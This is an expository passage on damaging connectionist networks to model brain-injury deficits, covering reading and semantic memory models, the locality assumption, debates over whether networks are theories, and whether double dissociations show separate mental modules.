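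Some support for attractors comes from people without brain damage. In *Connectionist modelling of word*, McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) compared a recurrent network with people trying to read degraded words. They found the same paradoxical pattern of errors in both, traced the network's errors to its attractors, and concluded only that normal adult reading may work in a similar way.

### The food words

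One result did not fit this account. When Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network still read 75% of food words correctly, compared with 34% for the next best category. This difference was statistically significant at the 0.01 level, and no other lesion had this effect.

The network had no separate store for knowledge about food, though a neuropsychologist might propose one to explain a patient like this. Every category used the same meaning units and clean-up units, and nobody had given foods special treatment. Hinton and Shallice then trained a second network that differed from the first only in its random starting weights. The same lesion in that network produced no advantage for food words.

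Plaut and Shallice found similar oddities when they removed 70% of the same connections in two networks with other designs. Both did best on animal words. One read 78% of them correctly but only 3% of words for parts of the body. The other read 96% of the animal words and 56% of the body-part words, and did worst on outdoor objects, at 26%, and foods, at 31%. Plaut and Shallice concluded that such selective losses depended at least as much on the particular network as on how the meanings were related.

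The significance test could not detect this, because every repetition of the lesion started from the same trained weights. Checking whether a result depends on those weights requires training more networks, which is easy with a model but impossible with a patient, whose brain developed only once. The result for food words shows that a large and reliable difference between categories can arise without any part of the network being devoted to one of them. It does not show that every category-specific deficit in patients is an accident of development.

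### Changing one design choice after another

Random starting weights could create or abolish one result, so other incidental choices might have created the main one. Plaut and Shallice therefore repeated the study, varying the connections, the way the network produced a response, the training method and the vocabulary. They rebuilt the original network and trained five others on the same 40 words. The new networks used a different code for letters. They also learned from slightly noisy spellings, so each attractor had to capture a range of starting patterns. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong words after 30% of the connections were removed at each of two sites. Most of the remaining failures were omissions.

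| Design | Letters to intermediate: correct | Wrong words | Intermediate to meaning: correct | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rebuilt | 38.1 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| No direct connections among meaning units | 21.9 | 11.8 | 42.9 | 4.1 |
| Fewer units, all connected | 38.1 | 31.5 | 50.1 | 8.6 |
| Clean-up at the intermediate layer | 27.9 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Intermediate units also do the clean-up | 29.4 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
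| Both separate clean-up and feedback | 31.5 | 14.0 | 46.9 | 2.5 |

All six networks made visual, semantic and mixed errors wherever they were damaged, except at a few sites where damage caused hardly any errors. But mixed errors did not always exceed the rate the formula predicts. In the network without direct connections among its meaning units, damage near the letters gave 46.7% visual and 16.9% semantic errors. The formula predicts 19.8% mixed errors from those rates, but only 14.9% appeared. Among the networks trained on noisy spellings, Plaut and Shallice found an excess of mixed errors only where the intermediate units helped to form the attractors. They tentatively suggest that spelling and meaning can then influence the same stage of processing. In the network without direct connections among meaning units, just three words, "pan", "hip" and "lip", accounted for 45% of all mixed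 errors.

The fully connected network got more words right than the one above it in the table, and also gave more wrong words. Plaut and Shallice attribute both to stronger attractors, which can pull a damaged pattern to the right meaning or to a wrong one. A clean-up unit needs three particular connections to combine two features and influence a third. In a network with a quarter of the possible connections, they put the chance of having all three at 0.25³, or 0.016, but this is the chance for a single clean-up unit. With 60 units, the chance that at least one has all three is about 61%. The fully connected network still has the advantage, since all 15 of its clean-up units have them, but the gap is smaller than it would be for a single unit.

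The most informative row is the one with clean-up at the intermediate layer. Damage after that layer left 14.1% of words correct and produced no wrong words. There were no later attractors to complete the damaged pattern, so the output stayed blurred and the response rule counted it as an omission. A more lenient rule would have accepted some of these patterns as words, so the lack of wrong words is partly due to the scoring.

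To remove the dependence on that rule, Plaut and Shallice added an output network that turned meanings into speech sounds, with its own clean-up units. A response now had to have one clear speech sound in each position, whether or not it formed a word in the vocabulary. The mix of errors remained. Damage to the clean-up of meaning, which had caused very few wrong words before, now caused an appreciable number, because the attractors for sounds turned a blurred meaning into a definite word. Wrong words became very rare only after damage to the clean-up of sounds, which left 50.3% of words correct on average. The site where damage caused few wrong words had therefore moved with the last set of attractors, which is much better evidence for their role than the zero in the table. LibreTexts' *Reading and Dyslexia in the Triangle Model* still teaches acquired dyslexia with a model of this general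 type, in which spelling, meaning and sound are linked and students can damage the pathways.

The output network seldom blended parts of different words, but Plaut and Shallice had designed and trained it to avoid such blends, so this by itself proves little. The network did give them an unexpected explanation for a rare type of error in patients, such as reading "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably via "symphony". Researchers had generally assumed that such errors required two faults, one visual and one semantic. In the network, a single lesion could shift the meaning produced for "bog" so that it was closest to that of "dog", and the intact output network then turned this slightly wrong meaning into "rat". Of 97 errors that were otherwise unrelated to the word presented, 12 followed this route, and only four happened in the reverse order, going through a word of similar meaning to one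 of similar spelling or sound.

Plaut and Shallice next changed the training method, because backpropagation sends error signals backwards through the connections, which real nerve cells are unlikely to do. They trained another network as a deterministic Boltzmann machine, which learns in much the same way as Hinton and Sejnowski's network but has units that take graded values instead of switching at random. After damage near the input, this network made four to eight times as many errors, but in much the same proportions. It also made more mixed errors than the formula predicts at every site, and it rarely produced blends even though nobody had trained it to avoid them.

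The same network reproduced some patients' ability to tell real words from invented ones even when they cannot read the real ones. Plaut and Shallice counted a string of letters as a word if the network could recreate its spelling accurately. On words it could not read, the damaged network scored 2.08 on d′, a measure of discrimination that is 0 for guessing, compared with 1.74 for one patient on a difficult set of words. Hinton and Shallice had tried to show this ability in the original network with a looser version of their response rule and had failed. The success therefore depends on how one defines the task for the network, and Plaut and Shallice acknowledge that their definition was not well constrained.

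With a new vocabulary of 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, the damaged network made the same mixture of errors. Damage to the two pathways could now also produce opposite deficits, an effect first described in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (1991). The modellers gave concrete words an average of 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7, a difference that was an assumption about human meanings. Shillcock makes the related criticism that the model's behaviour on particular categories depends on choices about the number of features.

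Plaut and Shallice concluded that the mixture of errors follows from three properties: words with similar spellings have similar spelling patterns and words with similar meanings have similar meaning patterns, but similar spellings don't imply similar meanings; training reduces error by small changes to the weights; and the network uses attractors to turn spelling into meaning. They did not claim that all three were necessary. All of their networks had distributed patterns, for example, so the simulations can't show what would happen without them. The evidence is strongest for attractors, because lesions at or beyond the last set of attractors allowed a direct comparison.

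The networks matched patients less well on error rates. In seven patients, between 25% and 95% of failures were wrong words, with a median of 59%. The figure exceeded 30% in only one of the 19 combinations of network and lesion site that Plaut and Shallice compared. They blame the small vocabulary and the strict response rule, both of which they had chosen for convenience. This is reasonable, but it also means that the model explains which kinds of error occur together much better than how often they occur.

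### Retraining depends on where the damage was

The earlier networks had relearned quickly after damage and had also improved on words left out of the retraining. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) used a version of the 40-word network to ask whether these effects depended on where the network was damaged.

He had a practical reason. Max Coltheart and Sally Byng had treated a postal worker who had trouble understanding written words after a head injury. They chose 24 words containing "-ough", such as "bough" and "cough", and taught him 12 of them with pictures illustrating their meanings. His score on these rose from 4 to 12. On the 12 untreated words it rose from 1 to 7, although learning the meaning of "bough" should not help anyone understand "cough". Other patients had improved only on the words they practised.

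Plaut removed either half of the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units or 30% of those from the letters to the intermediate units. Each lesion reduced accuracy to about 20%. He divided the words into two sets of 20, each with the same number of words that the damaged network could still read, and retrained the network on one set for 50 passes. He then returned to the damaged weights and repeated the procedure with the sets exchanged. The results are averages over 20 lesions at each site.

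After damage to the clean-up pathway, the network read more than 90% of the practised words within 20 passes. Accuracy on the unpractised words rose from 20% to 68%, a gain about 61% as large as the gain on the practised words. After damage near the letters, the network took more than 40 passes to reach 90% on the practised words, and the unpractised words did not improve. Damage to the connections between the intermediate and meaning units gave an intermediate result, with the unpractised words gaining 24% as much as the practised ones.

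Plaut argues that practice on some words improves others if they need similar corrections to the weights. The clean-up units have to complete rough meanings, and words with similar meanings need to be completed in similar ways, so changes that help "cat" also tend to help "dog". The connections from the letters have to turn similar spellings into different meanings, so changes that help "cat" may not help "cot" and may even harm it.

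This limits what one can infer from the earlier recovery experiments. Words that share weights can fail to help one another if they need conflicting changes, so a lack of spontaneous improvement doesn't show that the network stores each word separately.

Plaut suggested that clinicians could locate a patient's fault more precisely by checking whether recovery spreads to unpractised words. The fault would be close to meaning if recovery spreads and close to the letters if it does not. The postal worker's recovery fits the first prediction but is not a test of it, because his assessment had placed the fault only somewhere between spelling and meaning, and both of Plaut's lesions fall within that range. A test would require patients whose faults had been located by other means before retraining. A second simulation had a more immediate implication for therapy. Retraining on words that were untypical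 of their categories helped the unpractised words more than retraining on typical ones.

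## The semantic memory model and the dispute over explanation, 1990 to 1994

Hinton and Shallice's damaged reading network did better on food words than on other words, but a second copy they trained did not, so the result gave them little insight into patients who lose one category of knowledge. In *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, Farah and McClelland (1991) built a network in which such a loss follows from the design and does not depend on the random starting weights.

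In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described four people who had recovered from herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, and had become much worse at identifying living things than objects. One identified 75% of pictured objects but none of the animals and plants. Another could define 79% of objects from their spoken names but only 8% of living things. He described a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers", but for a parrot he answered "don't know". Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy found patients with the opposite problem. One matched pictures of the same animal perfectly but scored only 69% with objects.

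Warrington and her colleagues proposed that the brain stores knowledge of how things look separately from knowledge of how they are used. The more obvious conclusion is that it stores knowledge of living and non-living things separately. People tell a leopard from other animals mainly by its looks and a desk from other furniture mainly by its use, so losing visual knowledge should impair knowledge of living things more. Some exceptions to the divide between living and non-living things support this proposal. Patients who had lost knowledge of living things also had trouble with gemstones and fabrics, and a patient who had lost knowledge of most objects still knew about bridges and windmills. People may know all of these mainly by sight.

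But this proposal seems to predict that a patient who has lost only visual knowledge should still know what animals do. One patient identified only 58% of animals from non-visual descriptions that healthy people had rated easy, and one of Farah's own patients had trouble saying which animal provides wool.

### Sixty visual units and twenty functional ones

To decide how much visual and functional knowledge to give the network, Farah and McClelland asked 42 students to read dictionary definitions. Half underlined every word about a thing's appearance, and half underlined every word about what it does or is for. Living things had an average of 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. Non-living things had 1.57 visual and 1.11 functional, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Even non-living things had more visual descriptions than functional ones, which is not quite what Warrington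 had proposed.

The network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning. Farah and McClelland made 60 of the meaning units visual and 20 functional because visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones by about three to one overall. Units were connected in both directions within and between the three groups, except that name and picture units were connected only through the meaning units.

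The network learned ten living and ten non-living things, each represented by a random pattern of +1s and −1s. The pattern for a living thing used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and the pattern for a non-living thing used 9.4 and 6.7. No unit was reserved for one category. Training adjusted the weights until a picture produced the right meaning and name, and a name produced the right meaning and picture. It also shrank every weight by 2% after each pass, which spread the associations over more connections and made the network more resistant to damage.

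Farah and McClelland then destroyed each visual unit, or each functional unit, with a set probability, and repeated each lesion five times. A response counted as correct if it was closer to the right name or picture than to any of the other 19. The table gives their scores beside the average number of meaning units each thing would have left, calculated from the averages above.

| Units destroyed | Living: units left | Living: correct | Non-living: units left | Non-living: correct |
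|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 100% | 16.1 | 100% |
| 40% of visual | 11.8 | 86% | 12.3 | 91% |
| 60% of visual | 8.5 | 70% | 10.5 | 88% |
| 80% of visual | 5.3 | 22% | 8.6 | 80% |
| 99% of visual | 2.3 | 5% | 6.8 | 73% |
| 40% of functional | 17.4 | 100% | 13.4 | 93% |
| 80% of functional | 16.5 | 100% | 10.7 | 87% |
| 99% of functional | 16.1 | 100% | 9.5 | 73% |

Destroying nearly all the visual units reduced accuracy on living things to 5%, the rate expected from guessing among 20 items. Destroying nearly all the functional units did not affect accuracy on living things but lowered accuracy on non-living things by 27 percentage points. The network therefore showed a double dissociation between the two categories, although no part of it was dedicated to either.

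The number of remaining units explains much of it. With about 12 units left, the network scored 86% on living things and 91% on non-living things. With about 8.5 left, it scored 70% and 80%. The network mostly did badly on whatever had lost most of its pattern, though the match isn't exact, since it scored 73% on non-living things with either 9.5 or 6.8 units left. Damage to the visual units removed most of the pattern for living things because most of that pattern was visual.

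The opposite deficit is much weaker. Farah and McClelland also compared the pattern over the meaning units with the correct one by multiplying the two unit by unit and adding up the products, scaled so that the intact network scored 1. By this measure, functional damage harmed both categories almost equally. With 80% of the functional units removed, non-living things scored 0.49 and living things 0.51. With 99% removed, they scored 0.36 and 0.40.

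The main result held up in four variants of the network. One had half the training, one had twice the training, one was trained without shrinking the weights, and one had 40 visual and 40 functional units. This is stronger evidence than a single network could give. It is also what we would expect if the result comes from the proportions, which stayed lopsided in every variant.

### Why the undamaged units failed

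Farah and McClelland then looked only at the functional units after damage to the visual ones. They had not touched a single functional unit, yet the functional part of the pattern deteriorated, and it deteriorated more for living things:

| Visual units destroyed | Functional pattern, living | Functional pattern, non-living |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.65 | 0.81 |

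A unit in this network reaches its proper activation partly because other units in the same pattern support it. In the pattern for a living thing, an average functional unit has support from 16.1 visual units and 1.1 other functional units, so about 94% of its supporting units are visual. For a non-living thing the figure is about 62%. Destroying the visual units therefore removes almost all of this support for living things, but less than two-thirds of it for non-living things. The name or picture still activates the functional units directly. Farah and McClelland describe the loss of support as a lack of "critical mass", meaning that too little of the pattern is left to activate the rest.

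This removes the objection to Warrington's proposal, since a patient could lose only visual knowledge and still forget where wool comes from. It does not show that the proposal is right, because damage to a separate store for living things, if the brain had one, would also impair both visual and functional knowledge. The relative severity of the two deficits is more informative. There is no particular reason to expect damage to a separate store to spare functional knowledge, whereas in the network visual knowledge suffers most. Several of the patients whom Farah and McClelland reviewed were also worse on visual questions than on others.

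They used the same network to explain an even more selective loss. McCarthy and Warrington had described a patient who could identify 94% of living things from pictures but only 33% from spoken words, while he did well with objects either way. When he heard the word "dolphin", he said it was "a fish or a bird", though he could talk about dolphins at some length when he saw a picture of one. McCarthy and Warrington suggested that the brain might have four separate stores, one for each combination of category (living things or objects) and input (pictures or spoken words).

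Farah and McClelland cut only the connections from the name units to the visual meaning units. With 80% of these connections gone, the network still got everything right from pictures, but from names it got only 66% of non-living things and 30% of living things right. With all of them gone, accuracy from names fell to zero for living things but rose to 80% for non-living things. It rose because the remaining 20% of the connections had been sending misleading signals that disrupted the support from the functional units. A study that stopped after cutting 80% of the connections would have overestimated how much the network needed them to understand the names of non-living things.

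The same lesion casts doubt on a diagnostic rule. Shallice had proposed that a patient who fails on the same items every time has lost the knowledge itself, while a patient who fails on different items each time has trouble reaching it. The lesion damaged only the network's access to its knowledge, yet the network failed on the same items every time, because some patterns depended more than others on the missing connections.

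### The locality assumption

In 1994, Farah turned this into a general criticism of her field in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published her article with replies from other researchers. Neuropsychologists usually infer what a damaged part did from what the patient can no longer do. That inference is sound only if the undamaged parts keep working as before. Farah called this the locality assumption. She traced it to the idea that the mind consists of modules that exchange very little information while they work, and argued that the assumption is probably false in general.

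Two units are enough to show what depends on it. Let v and f each receive an outside input e and some support s from the other:

v = e + s·f
f = e + s·v

Both settle at e/(1 − s). Removing v leaves f with only e, so f loses a fraction s of its activity. If s is 0, f is unaffected and the locality assumption holds. If s is 0.5, f loses half of its activity although it is undamaged, and an experimenter who measured f would wrongly conclude that f was damaged. The assumption can also hold in a heavily connected network if activity flows only from f to v, because f then does not depend on v.

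Farah's argument rested on three cases, one of which was knowledge of living things. The second was patients with damage to one parietal lobe, who respond slowly to a target on the side opposite the injury if a cue has just drawn their attention to the other side. On the locality assumption, they have lost a part that disengages attention. But a network in which the two sides compete for attention behaves the same way when one side is damaged, even though it has no such part. The third case was people who no longer recognise faces but learn a face's correct name faster than a wrong one. This suggests that recognition survives but is cut off from awareness. In a network, however, damaged face knowledge can be too weak to produce a name but still strong enough to speed up relearning, much as the Boltzmann machine's words recovered quickly after damage.

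In each case Farah thought that dropping the assumption led to a more plausible picture of the normal mind. This argument depends on how much brain regions actually support one another, which the simulations assume. Dropping the assumption also creates a problem, because a deficit could then come from damage almost anywhere. Farah proposed assuming instead that processing is graded, distributed and interactive, then building networks that work this way and seeing which of them produce the deficit when damaged.

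David Plaut, who had studied the damaged reading network with Shallice, replied that such models challenge strong modularity but not the locality assumption. In the two equations, the rule for f is the same before and after v is removed; only its input changes. If "working as before" means following the same rule, locality holds in all of these networks. But Farah's criticism still applies to interpreting deficits, because a neuropsychologist can observe only what f produces, and can read a deficit as the loss of one part's function only if the output of the other parts also stays the same.

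### Is a damaged network a theory?

Michael McCloskey, a cognitive psychologist, had raised a more basic objection in 1991. He argued that a network is not a theory of reading or of a reading disorder just because it reads like a person and, after a lesion, makes a patient's mistakes. In his view, a theory has to identify which features of the system produce the behaviour and why. Someone who has only trained a network and damaged it may not know this, in which case the network also needs explaining. McCloskey suggested treating networks like laboratory animals. Experiments on rats can help researchers develop a theory of human memory, even though a rat is not itself a theory.

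*Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* makes a related complaint. In an ordinary theory, each entity stands for something in particular, and researchers look for evidence that it exists. A typical network has dozens or hundreds of units and many more connections, none of which correspond to anything known to exist in the mental activity being modelled.

The semantic memory network is a useful test of these objections because it is unusually easy to inspect. Farah and McClelland labelled its groups of units, and they could trace each deficit to the proportions of visual and functional units and the support that units give one another. Yet the program contained many details that Warrington's proposal doesn't specify, including the learning rule, the activation function, the scoring rule and the number of things to learn. The four variants changed the amount of training, the shrinking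 of weights and the balance of visual and functional units, but not the number of things learned or the scoring rule, which had affected the results so much in the reading network. The general explanation therefore looks sound, but the exact scores may depend a good deal on choices that nobody meant as claims about people.

Mark Seidenberg, whose model of reading aloud had been McCloskey's main example, replied in 1993. He argued that networks can contribute to explanation when their behaviour follows from a small number of general principles that modellers did not invent for the task. If the same principles account for reading, memory and the effects of damage, they explain more than a separate description of each would. This answers the charge that a network can only copy its data. But someone must still show that the principles, and not some incidental setting, produced the result, which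 is much of what McCloskey had demanded.

### Explanation after training

Some philosophers thought that the real novelty was the order of work. Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, starts from the competence model, an abstract description of the solution to a problem, such as a grammar, that leaves open how a system carries it out. Classical cognitive scientists expected the mind to use explicit or tacit knowledge of such a description. On the standard connectionist view, which Clark attributes to Paul Smolensky, the description fits only an idealised part of a network's behaviour, and the network contains no knowledge of it. Clark contrasts this "Newtonian" view with a "rogue" one, in which one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, contains that knowledge.

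In principle, a lesion could help decide between these views, since a separate system containing the rules might be damaged while the rest was spared. But such a selective loss would not prove that a separate system existed, because the semantic memory network could lose a category that had no system of its own.

Clark's 1993 book *Associative Engines* took this further. According to Green's (1994) review, the book reverses the usual order of explanation. A classical theorist writes down abstract principles and then looks for a mechanism that could carry them out, whereas a connectionist trains a network on the task without assuming any principles, then analyses it to find which principles describe what it does. Cluster analysis, for instance, groups the inputs that produce similar patterns of activity, and principal components analysis finds the few directions in which the patterns vary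 most. Clark did not regard these statistical summaries as the real explanation, because they leave out important facts about how the network changes over time. Green wondered why anyone would assume that the underlying mechanism had to be a network.

Lesioning is also a way to analyse a trained network. Cluster analysis could show that the semantic memory network represents two animals with similar patterns, but, like recording, it could not show whether the outputs depend on that similarity.

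van Gelder, in *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation*, took the changes over time as his starting point. He argued that a network's behaviour can be explained by its path through an abstract space whose points are its possible states. The account of how the damaged reading network turned "cat" into "cot" is an explanation of this type, because it follows a pattern across a boundary that the lesion has moved.

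Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, complained that Clark never says which parts of a network represent something, what they represent, or when in training they begin to do so. The problem also arises in lesion studies. Farah and McClelland could call a unit "visual" because they had assigned it that role, but when a network has organised its own hidden units, the experimenter needs some other reason for saying what a lesion removed.

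Stich also distinguished the modest claim that a trained network does a task in something like the way people do from the stronger claim that people also learn the task in the same way. He doubted the stronger claim because backpropagation is so unlike anything in the brain. Farah and McClelland made only the modest claim and said their training procedure was merely a tool for setting the weights.

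Three decades later, philosophers returned to these questions with much larger networks. They now wanted to explain the networks themselves, so it no longer mattered whether a unit corresponded to anything in a human mind. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study a complex trained network as biologists study an organism, by working out which components matter and how they act together. Besides experimental manipulation, they recommend decomposing a behaviour into smaller functions, localising each function in a part of the system, and recomposing the system from what the researchers believe they have learned.

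Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team found units that seemed to detect curves, and traced their connections back through five layers and about 50,000 weights. The units might have been responding to particular curved objects, so the team tested them with artificial images and found that they responded to curves of any colour or filling. The team then set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of how the detector worked, and it responded to images much as the original did.

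Kästner and Crook call this last step a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. In the same terms, McCloskey's objection is that a lesion producing the expected deficit is a weak test if several different designs would produce it too. For example, damage to a design with separate stores or to one with separate kinds of knowledge would produce the loss of knowledge about living things. A working copy is harder to build by accident, but it doesn't rule out another design with the same responses.

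They also consider the worry that networks are too distributed to divide into parts with different jobs. They reply that a part may be a pattern spread across many units or layers, not just a single unit or layer. How far a network can be divided is a matter of degree, they say, and researchers have to find out by trying.

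## Whether selective deficits reveal separate parts, 1993 to 2012

Neuropsychologists had long treated the double dissociation as their best evidence that the mind has separate parts. A standard example is two patients, KT and WB, with opposite reading problems. KT could read all regular words and invented words but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which break the usual rules of pronunciation. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. As Bullinaria recounts, Max Coltheart and colleagues, among others, concluded that reading aloud uses two modules, one that stores whole words and one that applies rules for turning letters into sounds. KT's problem would then come from damage to the first module and WB's from damage to the second.

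The argument fails if a system without two such modules can produce the same pair of deficits. Wood's small memory network had already produced opposite deficits without separate stores, but neuropsychologists could dismiss it as too small. From 1993, several groups looked for double dissociations in larger networks that had developed an internal organisation during training. Two papers published in 1995 seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

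### When one resource is enough

Some double dissociations need only one part. Suppose two tasks rely on the same hidden units, but their scores fall at different rates as units are lost:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with 80% of the units left | 90% | 70% |
| Patient with 40% of the units left | 20% | 40% |

The patients differ only in how many units they have lost, but each is better at a different task, so this looks like a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact. Bullinaria cites an example from Devlin and colleagues, a network in which the amount of damage determines whether it does worse on living things or man-made objects.

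Comparing the patients on each task, rather than the tasks within each patient, makes a resource artefact easy to recognise. If a single resource is responsible, the patient with more of it should do at least as well as the other on both tasks, which is true of the first patient here. If one patient does better on task A and the other does better on task B, the amount of damage alone cannot explain the result.

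This check assumes that more damage never improves a score. The exclusive-or network was an exception, but only because its output had stopped firing, which is usually easy to spot.

### Concrete and abstract words

Two patients with deep dyslexia pass the check. CAV read more abstract words than PW (55% against 13%) but fewer concrete words (36% against 67%). A neuropsychologist might well propose a separate module for each type of word.

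Plaut and Shallice produced both deficits in one of their reading networks, which they had trained on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words. The network had 32 letter units, 98 meaning units and 61 units for speech sounds, but only ten units in each intermediate and clean-up layer. Removing connections from the letter units to the intermediate units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Plaut and Shallice had not reserved any units for either type of word.

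The network used both pathways for both types of word, but to different extents. The clean-up units respond to combinations of features, and concrete words had about 18 features each, compared with about five for abstract words. Concrete words therefore have many more combinations, because 18 features form 153 pairs and five form ten. When damage near the letters distorts a concrete word's meaning, the clean-up units can often repair it. They help less with abstract words, so damage near the letters impairs reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and damage to the clean-up pathway impairs it less.

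Two types of word can show opposite deficits even if both use the same two pathways, provided they rely on them in different proportions. Suppose a concrete word gets 40% of its support from the direct pathway and 60% from the clean-up pathway, while an abstract word gets 90% and 10%. Halving the direct pathway's contribution leaves the concrete word with 80% of its support and the abstract word with 55%. Halving the clean-up pathway's contribution leaves them with 70% and 95%. Each lesion does more harm to a different type of word, so this pattern also passes the check for a resource artefact.

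The inference to two modules is partly right here, because one pathway produces a rough meaning and the other completes it. But someone who had seen only the deficits would have guessed that one pathway was for reading abstract words and the other for reading concrete words.

Plaut returned to this result in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). He wrote that the network had no separable components and that its specialisation was "not transparently related to the network's structure". He also examined how the effects varied across individual lesions of equal size, which made him doubt conclusions drawn from single patients. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, explain that on average damage near the letters impaired abstract words more and damage to the clean-up pathway impaired concrete words more, but a single random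 lesion at either site could do the opposite.

Neuropsychologists see the effects of individual lesions, not averages over many lesions. In 1993 only one patient, CAV, was known to read abstract words better than concrete ones. In the network, this pattern normally follows damage to the clean-up pathway, but an unusual lesion near the letter units can also produce it. We cannot tell from the reading scores which kind of damage CAV had.

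### Rules and exceptions in a small network

Bullinaria and Chater studied the question with a simpler task, which they first described at a conference in 1993. A network had to copy a pattern of eight bits. But if the first four bits were all the same, it had to reverse the last three. Of the 256 possible patterns, 224 follow the copying rule and 32 are exceptions. Bullinaria and Chater gave the network 16 hidden units and showed it each exception twice as often as each regular pattern. The table gives some of the strongest dissociations they found.

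| Damage | Errors on regular patterns | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All weights scaled down equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Noise added to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection from the input removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different connection from the input removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows form a clear double dissociation, and each lesion removed only one connection. A second network, trained with a method that adds hidden units as it learns, gave similar results.

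Bullinaria and Chater did not regard this as a serious challenge to neuropsychology. The lesions that impaired regular patterns gave weaker dissociations, which were more likely to have arisen by chance. The network also had only twice as many hidden units as it needed, so a few individual units and connections had a large effect. Losing one of them could produce a selective deficit even if it had no identifiable function. When Bullinaria and Chater disturbed all the weights, the exceptions were always more impaired than the regular patterns in the strongest dissociations.

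### Why regular items resist damage

The advantage for regular items begins in training, because learning one item changes weights that other items also use. Bullinaria showed this with a partly trained reading network. He trained it further on one word at a time and measured the error on "tint". Practice on "dint" reduced the error, since both words need the same vowel. Practice on "pint" increased it, and practice on "comb" made little difference. Practice on "dint" helped "tint" more than practice on "tint" itself did. The network already read "tint" so well that further practice on it hardly changed the weights, while the larger error on "dint" led to larger changes.

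Across a whole vocabulary, the changes for regular words add up while those for irregular words partly cancel out, so the network learns regular words sooner. By the end of training, the net input to their output units is also further past the threshold for a correct answer.

This margin determines how much damage an item can withstand. Bullinaria counted an output as correct if its net input was beyond 2.2 in the right direction, meaning an activation above 0.9 or below 0.1. In a large network, removing a random share of the hidden units reduces the net input by about the same share. An item with a net input of 11 therefore stays correct until 80% of the hidden units are gone, while an item with a net input of 4.4 fails once half are gone. Items tend to fail in the reverse of the order in which the network learned them.

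In a small network, one hidden unit can matter too much for this averaging to work. If one unit contributes +6 to an output and the others together contribute −4, the total is +2. Removing that unit changes the total to −4 and reverses the answer. Bullinaria measured this by dividing each contribution by the total, which gives a ratio of 3 in this example. With 30 hidden units, many of his network's contributions were larger than the total, but with 100 very few were. He estimated that avoiding the problem may take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

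In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater reported that the double dissociations disappeared as they made the networks larger, leaving only the selective loss of exceptions. They concluded that damage to a fully distributed network, one in which no unit or connection matters much on its own, could produce single dissociations but not double ones.

Damage to a network that reads all words through one set of hidden units would explain KT's reading but not WB's. Such a network loses irregular words first and tends to pronounce them as if they were regular, as patients like KT do. But it has no obvious way to lose invented words while keeping real ones, as WB did, because invented words depend on the regular pronunciations that damage affects least. On this account, the traditional argument for two modules still had some force.

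### How far the 1995 papers disagree

Bullinaria later argued that the two papers disagreed mainly about the meaning of "module". He and Chater had claimed that damage within a fully distributed network could not produce a double dissociation. Plaut had damaged two pathways that contributed differently to the two types of word. In *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, Bullinaria argued that the effects at each site fit the general account of which items resist damage. The remaining question was whether the two sites counted as modules.

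Definitions of "module" varied widely. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined modules as innate, hard-wired and closed to most information from elsewhere, whereas Coltheart's definition required none of these properties. Bullinaria suggested that everyone would be less confused if they avoided the word and described what their models did.

This settles the disagreement over averages, but not the one over individual lesions. If damage to a single pathway can impair either type of word, two patients with damage to that pathway could form a double dissociation, whatever the pathway is called. But Plaut's network had only ten units in each intermediate and clean-up layer, far fewer than Bullinaria's rule of thumb requires, so the reversals may have come from the network's small size.

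### Frequent exceptions

Another apparent counterexample is a network with 45 hidden units that Virginia Marchman trained to form English past tenses. She reported in 1993 that damage impaired regular verbs more than irregular ones, the opposite of what Bullinaria and Chater's account predicts. However, she had shown the network some irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Frequent practice gives an item a larger margin, as regularity does, and in her network frequency outweighed regularity.

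Bullinaria reproduced this reversal in a network with 100 hidden units by showing it one set of irregular items 20 times as often as one set of regular items. He then varied this ratio over five orders of magnitude and could obtain a dissociation in either direction. At a ratio of about 30, small lesions mainly impaired regular items, while large ones mainly impaired irregular items.

With only one kind of damage, this would be another resource artefact. But removing hidden units and removing connections affected the two kinds of item at somewhat different rates. Bullinaria combined different kinds and amounts of damage in a network large enough to avoid the problems of small ones, and obtained a double dissociation that a single resource could not explain. He acknowledged that his conclusion with Chater had not allowed for regularity and frequency working against each other.

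The example depends on carefully balanced frequencies, but it may still apply to patients because real languages contain this kind of balance. Hare and Elman had shown that irregular words tend to die out or become regular unless people use them often. We still have to check, for each pair of patients, whether the balance is close enough to explain their deficits.

### Double dissociations by chance

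Juola and Plunkett (1998) gave a simpler explanation in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. They found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and argued that these were just the two ends of a bell curve. Random lesions vary in their effects, so an experimenter who makes enough of them will find some that mainly impair one task and some that mainly impair the other.

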